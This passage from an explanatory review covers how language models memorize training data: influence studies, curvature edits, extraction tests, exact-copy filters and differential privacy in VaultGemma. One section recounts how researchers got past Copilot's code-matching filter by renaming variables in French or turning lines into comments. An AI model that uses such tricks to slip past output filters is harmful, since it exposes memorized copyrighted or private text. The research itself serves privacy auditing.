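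The researchers also looked for the answer to each question in the 500 documents most influential for that question. For the 7B model, they found it for 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the 35B model, they found it for 30 per cent of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. But documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model. A page of exercises on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

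The gap between 55 and 7.4 per cent partly reflects what the sample contained, since an answer can't be influential if it isn't there. A keyword search of part of the sample found a complete answer outside the top 500 for only one of the 20 arithmetic questions. A fairer comparison uses only the documents in which the researchers found an answer, or the answer to one step, and it shows a smaller gap. For the 7B model, 9 of 43 such documents for mathematical questions ranked in the top 0.02 per cent, compared with 35 of 73 for factual questions.

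### Limits of the influence study

The most serious limitation is that the sample covers only part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents that a random sample would miss, in which case the study ranked only documents of minor importance. They consider this unlikely, because the top documents were plainly relevant and because it would be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Checking the whole corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining.

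The study also ignored the later training stages and treated the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, as fixed. It estimated the effect on the probability of an answer, not on whether the answer was right. The researchers did test the link between influence and accuracy on a smaller scale. When they removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

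On 36 questions that both models answered, the influence scores in one model had an average correlation of only 0.02 with those in the other, although both had trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different documents from the smaller one. The scores could also be very noisy, though noise alone would not produce the agreement between slope questions. Either way, a list of the documents behind a skill in one model can't be used to identify the documents behind it in another.

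*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's outputs to its training data, gives some support to these methods. In earlier tests on factual questions, a plain text search often did better because the questions shared words with their sources. When *DATE-LM* changed the task so that shared words no longer revealed the source, the tracing methods did better than the search. A skill is harder to check this way because no single document counts as the right source.

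The experiment on Python functions by Cook and colleagues, including Ruis, most directly challenges a simple reading of the evidence. Influential documents often contained a method in code, but the models in the experiment learned almost nothing they could use from code without worked examples. A page that explains slopes may therefore help only a model that has already learned from many other pages how to turn a formula into a result.

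### Comparing answers with corpus frequencies

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used a counting method that covers a whole corpus and needs no estimates of influence. They reasoned that a model that reproduces what it has read should favour answers that often appear with the question in its data, while a model that works answers out should depend less on how often the two appear together.

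The researchers first took short phrases from a test's questions and answers and paired question phrases with answer phrases of similar meaning. For each pair, they counted the documents in the corpus that contain both phrases and divided by the number of times the question phrase occurs. If a phrase about the capital of Belgium occurs 1,000 times and 600 documents contain both it and "Brussels", the pair's score is 0.6. They then calculated the probability the model assigns to the answer phrase given the question, and ranked all the pairs by corpus score and again by this probability. Their measure of memorization is the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

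They applied this mainly to Pythia models of different sizes and their corpus, the Pile, with four kinds of test:

| Test | Correlation | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | Strongest, above 0.35 | Rises |
| World knowledge (MMLU), subjects that mostly need facts | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| World knowledge (MMLU), subjects that need reasoning | Generally weaker | Falls |
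| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | Larger models produce more phrase pairs absent from the corpus |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

The correlations are for phrases of three tokens or words, the length at which the correlation was strongest for factual tests. In the most informative case, translation, the larger models did better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the corpus, but their choice of phrases did not follow how often those phrases appeared there. More relevant text seems to have made the models better translators without making them copy it.

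The result for mathematics is much weaker evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems, and researchers can't learn where a skill comes from by testing a model that lacks it. The measure also counts any lack of correlation as generalization, although a weak model's poor answers could produce the same result. Wang and colleagues excluded leaked questions by searching for runs of 8 and 14 tokens that the tests shared with the corpus. This search would miss the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues studied.

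In a further test, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions to resemble the corpus either more or less closely. Pythia 12B scored 28.7 per cent on quiz questions with the closer instructions and 23.2 per cent with the others. In mathematics it scored 2.7 and 2.8 per cent respectively, a difference too small to mean anything.

### Removing a skill

Retraining a model without a page can show whether a fact depended on that page, but a skill usually has no single source document to remove. Ruis and colleagues sampled 2.5 billion tokens and found 20 different documents with a method for calculating slopes among the most influential. The full corpus must contain many more, so deleting any one of them would probably make no measurable difference.

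Deleting every document on the subject might not be enough either, because models can carry a procedure over from one kind of text to another. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) trained models on invented algorithms written only in Python, and the models could then use them in other programming languages. In an experiment with artificial data, ordinary next-token training produced reusable components when several sources shared the same underlying mechanism. Text on subjects unrelated to a task can also contribute. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that began training on abstract procedural data later did better on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

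To remove a model's ability to regulate a pendulum clock, a developer would therefore have to delete far more than the Tebbutt page. Any text on the square-root law might be enough for a model that can already do algebra, and the developer could hardly delete all of school physics without damaging much else the model can do. But if Joan Tebbutt had invented an arbitrary procedure, such as a code for marking repairs inside the case, and her page were the only description of it, a model trained without that page would have nothing to learn the code from.

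## How far the result of one test predicts another

The four tests often give different results for the same page. A model might store recited text, facts and skills in different parts of its weights, or it might store them together and the tests might measure that mixture in different ways. If the parts are separate, researchers should be able to damage one without damaging the others. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

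### Sorting weights by curvature

Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. By the end of training, most small changes to the weights either raise the loss or leave it about the same. A direction is a particular combination of these changes. The loss has high curvature in a direction if a small step that way raises it steeply, and the direction is flat if the same step barely changes the loss.

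The loss on a single memorized passage tends to have high curvature, because a small change to the weights that the passage depends on can stop the model from reciting it correctly. But different passages depend on different directions in weight space. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 memorized passages. Each has its own private direction, in which a small step raises the loss on that passage by 10 units and doesn't affect the others. All of them also share one direction, used for grammar, in which a step of the same size raises the loss on every passage by 1 unit. Averaged over the sample, the loss rises by 0.01 units for a step in any private direction and by 1 unit for a step in the shared one. The average curvature is therefore a hundred times higher in the shared direction, although each passage is ten times as sensitive in its private direction.

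Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text. In three of the model's 32 layers, they split weight matrices into components and ranked these from most to least curved. They kept the top components, which accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did not need to know what the model had memorized to calculate the curvature, but they did use some memorized text to choose the layers.

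The edit affected some abilities far more than others:

| Task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | 48-token suffixes from the corpus: 99.9% to 3.4% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | School problems (GSM8K): 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page: 76.0% to 72.0% |
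| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |

The two versions of TriviaQA give the clearest comparison because they differ mainly in whether the model has to recall the fact. The edited model's score fell 13 points without the Wikipedia page and 4 points with it.

Accuracy fell most for rare facts. It changed by only a few points for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78 per cent of its original level for the chief executives of companies. However, the researchers did not count how often the corpus mentions these facts. They ranked the kinds of fact by a related measure from an earlier model with a different corpus.

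After the edit, the model could still reason through a mathematics problem but get the arithmetic wrong. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote identical working up to 20 + 80 + 160, but the original gave the correct total, 260, and the edited one gave 220. Some other answers changed more, but the pattern fits the scores on a harder test, where mathematics fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent and computer science stayed at about 26 per cent.

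### A graded separation

An edit to the weights that nearly wiped out recitation also damaged the other abilities to different degrees, and the damage varied as widely within recall as it did between abilities. This suggests that each ability uses a mixture of widely shared and narrowly used components, rather than its own separate part of the weights. Recitation depends mostly on the narrowly used components and logical reasoning mostly on the shared ones, with recall and arithmetic in between. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, a summary from the company where the researchers work, also describes a spectrum.

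The ranges in the table cover only the benchmarks that the researchers chose to compare, and other results fall outside them. The edited model kept only 40 per cent of its score on multi-step arithmetic, 63 per cent on counting objects and 88 per cent on puzzles about following directions. The researchers also did not measure counterfactual memorization, so their results do not show where it falls on the spectrum.

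General damage to the model might explain part of the pattern. The edit raised the model's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84, and any damage may affect tasks with exact answers first. But the researchers also tested an older method, which uses examples of memorized text to find individual weights to switch off. It raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.59, yet the model kept 90 per cent of its GSM8K score and 98 per cent of its closed-book TriviaQA score.

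That older method also cut recitation of text from the corpus to 6 per cent, so a developer can suppress one kind of recitation with little loss of recall or arithmetic. But the model could still complete 60 per cent of a set of memorized historical quotations, compared with 16 per cent after the curvature edit. The apparent strength of the link between recitation and recall therefore depends partly on how researchers try to separate them.

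### Why arithmetic suffered

Merullo and colleagues offer several explanations for the loss of arithmetic but say they can only speculate about which is right. A model of this size may have memorized many individual sums. It may use a collection of narrow rules that each work for a few sums, as Nikankin and colleagues concluded about Llama3-8B. Or it may have a precise general method that few passages of ordinary text require, such as the helix-based method Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

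All three would produce the same result, because low average curvature shows only that few passages in the sample depend on a component, not what the component does. Even a general method of addition would look flat if the sample contained few sums. Researchers could investigate by recalculating the curvature on text full of varied sums. The components of a general method should then be among the most curved, while components that each store a single sum should stay flat. Until someone does this, the result is not good evidence that the model had memorized its answers to arithmetic problems.

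### Recitation and general language ability

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, conclude that verbatim memorization is closely tied to a model's general ability to predict language. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training one copy of each on the original data, as a control, and another on almost the same data with a few new passages added at regular intervals. Any difference between the two copies should come from the added passages.

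Better models memorized more. After the same number of repetitions, copies of a model saved later in training could recite longer stretches of the added passages than earlier copies. A model with 2.8 billion weights recited more after 20 repetitions than one with 160 million did after 40. The models usually memorized less of a passage when the researchers shuffled its tokens, so ordinary linguistic structure seems to help a model memorize.

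Much of a recited passage may not need memorizing. In the smaller model, the control correctly predicted about 25 per cent of the tokens in the recited sequences, although it had never trained on them. To study the other tokens, the researchers copied internal activity from the model that had memorized a passage into the control. This could make the control produce at most the next one or two tokens of the passage. In most layers, more than half of the copies that produced the next token still did so when the control's own weights, learned from other text, processed the copied activity. In a few early layers the share was only about 30 per cent, so these layers probably store some of the memorized information.

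This makes recitation hard to remove. In a separate test on a model with 125 million weights, the researchers tried three methods for making the model forget a passage. They then moved the start or end of the prompt, or replaced a word with a similar one. For two of the methods, these changes raised the share of passages that the model could recite in full from 22 to 56 per cent. The changes had less effect with the third method, but it often left the model repeating itself. When Merullo and colleagues also varied the position of the prompt, the average stretch of text that their edited model could still match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

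The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The curvature edit removed most recitation, but it also made ordinary prediction somewhat worse and harmed recall more, which is roughly what Huang and colleagues would expect. It left logical reasoning almost intact, so recitation seems to be more entangled with some abilities than with others. Neither study establishes how far this holds for the largest models, and Huang and colleagues ran their main copying experiment on a model with only 160 million weights.

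They also found that when a model recites a text that seems to occur only once in the corpus, it may not have learned the text from that one occurrence. In Pythia 6.9B, 94 per cent of the recited sequences they sampled occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. Of the rest, which they examined by hand, over half followed a template, about a fifth were variants of other text with different spacing, punctuation or wording, and the others continued predictable patterns. Some of these sequences had more copies than a plain search could find, and an earlier version of the model could already produce others before training on them.

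Huang and colleagues tested single exposure directly by inserting new passages once each into the same model's training. At best, the model could recite about 12 tokens on average, and they expect less in normal pretraining, which uses larger batches. If a model of this size recites a long passage, the passage probably appeared more than once in its training data, so the recitation is poor evidence that the model needed any one page to learn it. Larger models may need fewer repetitions.

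### Rare cases and accuracy

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model sometimes has to memorize to be accurate. His argument concerns classification, in which a model gives each input a label, such as "bird". He applies the counterfactual definition of memorization to these labels.

A class usually contains many smaller groups. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species, from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few groups are common and many are rare, so the data has a long tail. Many groups will therefore appear only once in a training set, and the model may be unable to label a group's members correctly until it has trained on one of them.

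Some of these single examples belong to rare groups that are likely to turn up again, so memorizing them improves accuracy on new data. Others are oddities that will probably never recur, and memorizing them is useless. A single example does not show which kind it is, so a training method can only be sure of learning the useful ones if it also memorizes the useless ones. It must also memorize wrong labels on rare examples, since the training data may contain nothing to correct them.

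Feldman calculates how much a method's error rate rises if it does not memorize. Suppose there are 50,000 groups, with the second most common half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples would be the only member of their group. With ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error rate would be about 15 per cent, and a method that did not fit the training examples well would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

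Evidence that this happens with real data comes mainly from classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) says it is the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports support from both images and language but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) adds that a model is likely to memorize every example in the tail, though some of them make no significant difference to any test case. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorization can also help a model combine rare examples and features.

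The argument does not justify reciting software licences because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the texts that language models recite are neither rare nor mislabelled. It better fits a fact that only one page gives, such as the year Joan Tebbutt founded her workshop. No general pattern predicts the year, so a model that can recall it must have kept something from that page. For such facts, recall and counterfactual memorization should correlate, and any method that limits memorization should reduce recall of rare facts first. The effect of the curvature edit is consistent with this, since it did most damage to recall of facts that appear to be rare.

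### Learning a rule and its exceptions

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview essay, explains why memorizing exceptions can help a model learn a rule. Penguins differ from other birds in many ways, and a model that stores them as an exception does not have to distort what it has learned about birds in general.

In the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, some training labels follow a rule and the rest are random. Researchers can use the model to calculate when a single network can both apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the random labels. Nothing in the training data shows which labels are random, and unlike Feldman's rare examples, the random labels don't help the network label any other input.

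A network with a single layer of weights cannot do well at both learning a rule and memorizing randomly labeled exceptions to it. If its weights match the rule, its answers are unrelated to the random labels, and it has no spare parameters to store the exceptions. Networks with many spare parameters can use part of their internal representation for the rule and the rest for the exceptions.

How well these larger networks reproduce exceptions and answer new inputs depends on regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small during training. With almost no penalty, the networks reproduce every random label. A larger penalty can improve their answers on new inputs, but it also makes them reproduce fewer exceptions. For one kind of network, Farné and colleagues found a design that, with almost no penalty, reproduces every exception and also reaches the lowest error on new inputs that this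 kind of network can achieve.

They then tried the same task on photographs. Of the 6,144 training pictures, 1,228 were cars with random labels and the rest were cats and dogs with consistent labels. They tested each network at the penalty that gave the best results on new cats and dogs. A network with random, fixed internal features failed to reproduce many of the car labels, while a four-layer network that learned its own features reproduced all of them. A two-layer network that learned its features did better than the fixed one but still missed some labels. The researchers do not claim that the number of layers explains the difference, and they cannot yet say how training produces such features.

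A high score on the rule can therefore accompany either perfect or poor memory of the exceptions, depending on the network and how it was trained. Similarly, a language model's ability to regulate any pendulum clock is no evidence that it has either kept or lost Joan Tebbutt's phone number.

### Inferring one result from another

A result on one test is evidence for a second claim if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The strength of the evidence depends on the model as well as the tests. Calderon and colleagues studied recall of facts from Wikipedia and found that Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall about 74 per cent of the facts it could supply in their original passage, compared with about 6 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. Supplying a fact in its passage is therefore fairly good evidence that the larger model can recall it directly, but very poor evidence that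 the smaller one can.

The evidence from recitation also depends on the text. If a model recites the Tebbutt page, that is strong evidence that it could not have done so without training on that page, but only if no other page resembles it.

In the table below, "strong" evidence would usually settle the question, and "weak" evidence should change a tester's mind only slightly. The ratings are judgements based on the studies described so far, and they assume the tester ran the first test properly.

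| Known result | Claim to judge | If the result is positive | If the result is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | Counterfactual memorization | Strong for a long, unpredictable text with no near copies; almost none for boilerplate, which can have a very low score | Weak: the page may have improved the model's predictions without making it recite the text |
| Counterfactual memorization | Verbatim memorization | Weak: a page can leave a clear trace even if nobody can extract it | Almost none: the model may have learned the text from other copies |
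| Verbatim memorization | Factual recall | Weak to moderate: the fact is stored, but a reworded question may not bring it out | Almost none for a long passage; strong if the model cannot supply the fact even in its original sentence |
| Factual recall | Verbatim memorization | Almost none: in FictionalQA, models often learned facts without memorizing the documents | Almost none: a model can recite a biography and fail questions about it |
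| Verbatim memorization | Skill | Almost none about new cases; if the model recites test solutions, the tester should discard those problems | Almost none: a skill does not require reciting any text |
| Skill | Verbatim memorization | Almost none, if the problems are new | Almost none: the model may recite a method that it cannot use |
| Counterfactual memorization | Factual recall | Weak for a whole page; moderate if the tester scores only the tokens that state the fact | Almost none: other pages may give the same fact |
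| Factual recall | Counterfactual memorization | Strong if only one page gives the fact and the model could not guess or infer it; otherwise weak | Weak: the page may have improved only the prediction of its own wording |
| Counterfactual memorization | Skill | Almost none: a high score often reflects an odd format | Almost none: a skill usually comes from many pages |
| Skill | Counterfactual memorization | Almost none, unless the page is the only description of the procedure | Almost none: the page may have taught the model something else |
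| Factual recall | Skill | Weak: a model can state a rule that it cannot apply | Weak, unless the task depends on that fact |
| Skill | Factual recall | Strong for facts that the task cannot be done without; otherwise weak | Weak: the model may know the facts and fail at the calculation |

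## Judging a claim that training data is private

When a developer says that a model keeps its training data private, the evidence is usually one kind of measurement, most often a low extraction rate. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know exactly what the developer measured and what harm someone might suffer. If a model could cause that harm without having learned the data in the sense the developer measured, even a perfect result does not rule out the harm.

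Suppose Joan Tebbutt has taken her phone number off the Tebbutt Clocks website after getting abusive calls. She doesn't want a stranger to be able to get the number by asking a model for it, even in a question that shares no wording with the page, but she doesn't mind if the model can recite her advice on pendulums. A hospital patient may instead worry about someone learning that their record was in the hospital's training data. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that this would also reveal that the person was a patient.

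| Harm | What the model needs | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It prints a private letter | Verbatim or approximate memorization of the letter | Extraction tests that count near copies |
| It reveals that a patient's record was in the training data | A detectable trace of that record | Membership inference attacks, or a proof that limits them |
| It tells a stranger someone's phone number | Factual recall | Questions about the person in new words |
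| It works out from someone's messages that they are ill | Skill, with no memory of the person | Inferences about people who are not in the training data |

### Low recitation rates

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, contains a typical assurance about recitation, covering a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. The team took a large sample of training text, spread evenly across its sources, and tested for recitation using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. It counted exact copies and near copies within an edit distance of 10 per cent.

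Gemma 3 models reproduced long passages at a much lower rate than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The three larger models differed little from one another, and the smallest memorized less. Near copies were on average about 24 times as common as exact copies, so counting only exact copies would have missed nearly all of the memorization the test found. A reader comparing two developers' rates should check that both counted near copies.

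The Gemma Team also ran the memorized outputs through a Google service that detects personal information. The service flags text broadly and without using context, so it raises many false alarms. It still found no personal information in the memorized outputs of any Gemma 3 model, which is better evidence that there was none than the same result from a narrow detector would be.

How much better this evidence is depends on how many memorized outputs there were, since a few without personal information would prove little. The developers had also filtered certain personal information out of the training data. Filtering is a good way to protect people, but it means the result depends on the data as well as the model, and would not apply if a company trained the same model further on its customers' emails.

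The scan covered only outputs that matched the training text. If a user asks for Joan Tebbutt's number and the model gives it in its own words, the scan would not count the output as memorized because it does not resemble the page. The Gemma 3 result is fairly good evidence that the models seldom recite private passages, but weak evidence about whether they can answer questions about private people.

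### Filters against exact copying

Some developers leave the model unchanged and block copied text in its output. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stops every exact copy above a chosen length. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a run of tokens from the training data. If so, the model has to use a different token. The researchers stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that recognizes every item it holds but occasionally flags others by mistake. A filter holding every ten-token run from an 800-gigabyte corpus took up 40.5 gigabytes.

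The models still produced near copies that a reader would hardly distinguish from the original. When the filter blocked the exact next token, the output often continued with a spelling mistake, different spacing or "&" in place of "and", and then returned to the original text.

The researchers found the same weakness in a commercial product, GitHub's code assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. With the option on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from the computer game *Quake*. But when the researchers wrote the start of the function with French variable names, Copilot supplied the rest, also with French names. When they put a Python comment marker in front of each line, it supplied the function word for word as comments. GitHub may well have changed the filter since 2022, but any filter that looks for exact matches has this weakness.

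Later evidence supports this, including the near copies of *The Great Gatsby* that Cooper and colleagues extracted from Llama 2 70B. Deployed products also produce altered copies. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, got ChatGPT to reproduce song lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with slight changes.

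A developer could also block near copies, but would have to decide how similar a passage must be to count as one. Ippolito and colleagues tried a standard measure of overlap between texts and found up to twice as many memorized passages as with exact matching. They warn that the measure can miss memorized passages, and that a filter based on it could block a good deal of text that was not memorized.

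Even a perfect filter for runs of ten tokens copied from the training data may not protect a phone number. If the number takes up three tokens, the filter will let it through when the words around it differ from the source. Anyone with a copy of the model can also run it without the filter.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can change the trained model. Like counterfactual memorization, it compares a model trained with a piece of text to one trained without it. But its limit holds for every unit in the corpus, whereas the counterfactual memorization score is a measured average.

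Let D be a corpus, and let D′ be the same corpus with one unit blanked out. Let A be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let O be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of corpora and every O,

P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in O) + δ.

ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which one unit can raise the probability of a result. With ε = 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, usually far below one in a million. A result can be anything someone could work out from the finished model, such as "the model gives 01632 960417 when asked for Joan Tebbutt's number". The limit therefore applies to both recitation and factual recall.

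Private training usually changes how each batch of text alters the model's weights. In ordinary training, the software calculates an average change across all the sequences in a batch, and one very unusual sequence can have a large effect. In private training, it calculates the change for each sequence separately and scales down any that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise to the total.

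*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Google trained in this way from the start. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences. In any one direction of change, the typical size of the noise was about 0.61 times the most that one sequence could contribute. A single sequence's contribution is thus easily lost in the noise, especially because the software chose the sequences for each batch at random. If 10,000 sequences in a batch all push in the same direction, their combined contribution can be more than 16,000 times the typical size of the noise. Private training therefore lets a model learn what many sequences have in common, such as grammar, but makes it hard to learn what only one contains.

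### VaultGemma

VaultGemma has 1 billion weights. Its developers trained it on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2 27B, which is mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Its differential privacy guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Many developers who use differential privacy apply it only when they fine-tune a model on a smaller dataset. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorized personal information from its pretraining data, and private fine-tuning does not erase it. To judge a claim that a model "uses differential privacy", a reader needs to know which data the guarantee covers.

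The developers ran the same kind of extraction test on VaultGemma as on Gemma 3, using about a million training passages. They detected no exact or approximate memorization in VaultGemma, although they did in every other Gemma model. VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2, so later improvements to those do not explain the result.

A count of zero does not by itself rule out a large amount of memorization. If the passages were a random sample of the whole corpus, the tester could be 95 per cent confident only that the model had memorized fewer than about three passages in a million. In a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, which holds 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, that rate would amount to about 390,000 passages. The proof is stronger evidence because it applies to every sequence, including those outside the sample.

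Private training lowered VaultGemma's test scores. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, on four of the tests its developers report. Guessing earns about 25 per cent on the first two multiple-choice tests, 33 per cent on the third and almost nothing on TriviaQA, so the last column gives VaultGemma's gain over guessing as a share of Gemma 3's.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Share of advantage kept |
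|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 39% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 58% |
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.16 | 49.28 | 80% |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 28% |

Factual recall suffered most of the four. This fits Feldman's argument that limiting memorization should cause a model to lose rare facts first, but Gemma 3 1B, unlike VaultGemma, also learned by imitating a larger model, which may account for some of the gap. The developers judged VaultGemma about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. GPT-2, an ordinary model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 6.00 on TriviaQA.

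VaultGemma's score of 11.24 is low, but it means the model correctly answered about one quiz question in nine, even though nobody could detect any memorized text in it. It presumably learned most of those answers from facts stated in many training sequences.

### Facts that several sequences repeat

The limit of a factor of 7.4 holds for one sequence. If a fact appears in two sequences, the limit applies twice, and the factor becomes 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55. For *k* sequences it is e^(kε). Suppose that a model trained without Joan Tebbutt's number would produce it by chance one time in a million. Setting aside the small δ term, the guarantee allows the following:

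| Sequences that contain the number | Largest factor | Highest probability that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | about 7 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | about 55 in a million |
| 5 | 22,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | no limit |

If the number appears in only one training sequence, it is about as safe as if the model had never trained on it. If it appears in five, the privacy guarantee would allow the model to reveal it to one in fifty people who ask for it, and if it appears in seven, the guarantee sets no limit on how often the model could reveal it.

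Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that if the same sequence occurs more than once because the software sampled a document repeatedly, the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Their software could sample a document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. They also packed text into sequences without regard to where a document began or ended, so one long document could fill several sequences. The guarantee therefore protects a single sequence rather than a whole document or person. If someone mentions an illness in five emails, those emails may count as five units.

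The figures in the table are upper bounds, not predictions of VaultGemma's behavior. Five sequences among billions may well leave no usable trace in a model of this size. But when a fact appears in several sequences, the proof no longer settles whether the model will reveal it, and neither does the extraction test, because it measured recitation. If a hundred business directories print Joan Tebbutt's number, testing whether VaultGemma will give it out requires asking the model for it in many wordings.

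A fact stated on many pages is often not private, and a model that could not learn such facts would be of little use. But information that was never meant to be public also gets copied. A leaked home address can reach dozens of websites in a day, and each reply in an email thread may quote all the earlier messages. A developer could offer a stronger guarantee by treating everything from one person as a single unit. This is feasible for an email service that knows who its users are, but nobody can reliably tell who wrote what on the web. Such a unit would also leave out what other people write about that person.

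### Inferring personal details from a user's text

A model can also expose something about a person who does not appear in its training data. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they can't collect a clock on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday because they spend four hours at the hospital on those days, and adds that they have to watch how much they drink. With general medical knowledge and some skill at combining clues, a model can guess that they are on dialysis. A search of the training data for this person and an extraction test would both find nothing, and a differential privacy guarantee would not prevent the guess, because no single sequence taught the model the skill.

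Staab, Vero and colleagues tested this ability in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess matched human annotators' labels about 85 per cent of the time, though the users had not confirmed those labels. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so there is little reason to think the risk has shrunk.

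KC and colleagues extend the argument to what happens to an inference after it is made. In their hypothetical example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the diagnosis. The survivor confides in a chatbot whose memory feature saves what users say for use in later conversations. The survivor later asks the chatbot for help with an insurance form. The draft omits the cancer but includes regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software puts the applicant in a higher risk group. Nobody has reproduced a record, and KC and colleagues argue that each step could be lawful on its own.

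Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. The example contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does identify a common confusion about the word "memory". An assurance about training data covers only the model's weights, where nobody can look up a fact and remove it. What a chatbot saves about its users is a separate record, which the company can usually find and delete.

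Testers should check for this kind of inference by writing profiles of invented people and comparing the model's guesses with those of someone who knows only how common each attribute is. If 60 per cent of the profiles describe women, a model that guesses sex correctly 60 per cent of the time has done no better than always guessing "woman". Because the people are invented, a correct guess cannot come from recognizing a real person in the training data.

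### What the assurances do establish

These assurances still have some value. Low extraction rates matter most when the harm is copying long passages, and a 50-token prefix is in one respect a severe test, because few ordinary users will type 50 tokens of a stranger's letter exactly as written, and anyone who can already has part of the letter. Measuring the rates in the same way for successive models also shows whether a developer is getting better at preventing recitation.

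Unlike an extraction test, a differential privacy guarantee holds for any prompt and any attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as the developer carried out the training correctly. For a detail that appears in a single sequence, a low ε is about the best assurance available, and it also limits the membership inference that might worry the hospital patient.

Critics of these assurances often make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much a model has memorized. Extracting a whole chapter of a novel doesn't show that the model holds its entire training corpus verbatim, because the weights are far too small to hold it. Memorization is also very uneven, and a model that can reproduce *1984* may have memorized almost nothing from most of the other books it trained on.

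People who want to demonstrate extraction choose texts that the model is likely to have memorized. The nine lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI included some of the best-known songs in Germany, which many websites presumably quote. Extracting those lyrics is strong evidence that the model memorized them, but very weak evidence that it memorized an obscure song that appears on one page, and even weaker evidence that it memorized one person's medical record.

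A low average memorization rate is equally weak evidence about any one page. To find out whether the model memorized Joan Tebbutt's phone number, someone has to test for that number.

### Regulators and courts on information in the weights

Regulators and courts disagree about whether a model contains the personal data or songs it was trained on. Their answers depend largely on whether they consider how the model stores information or what people can extract from it.

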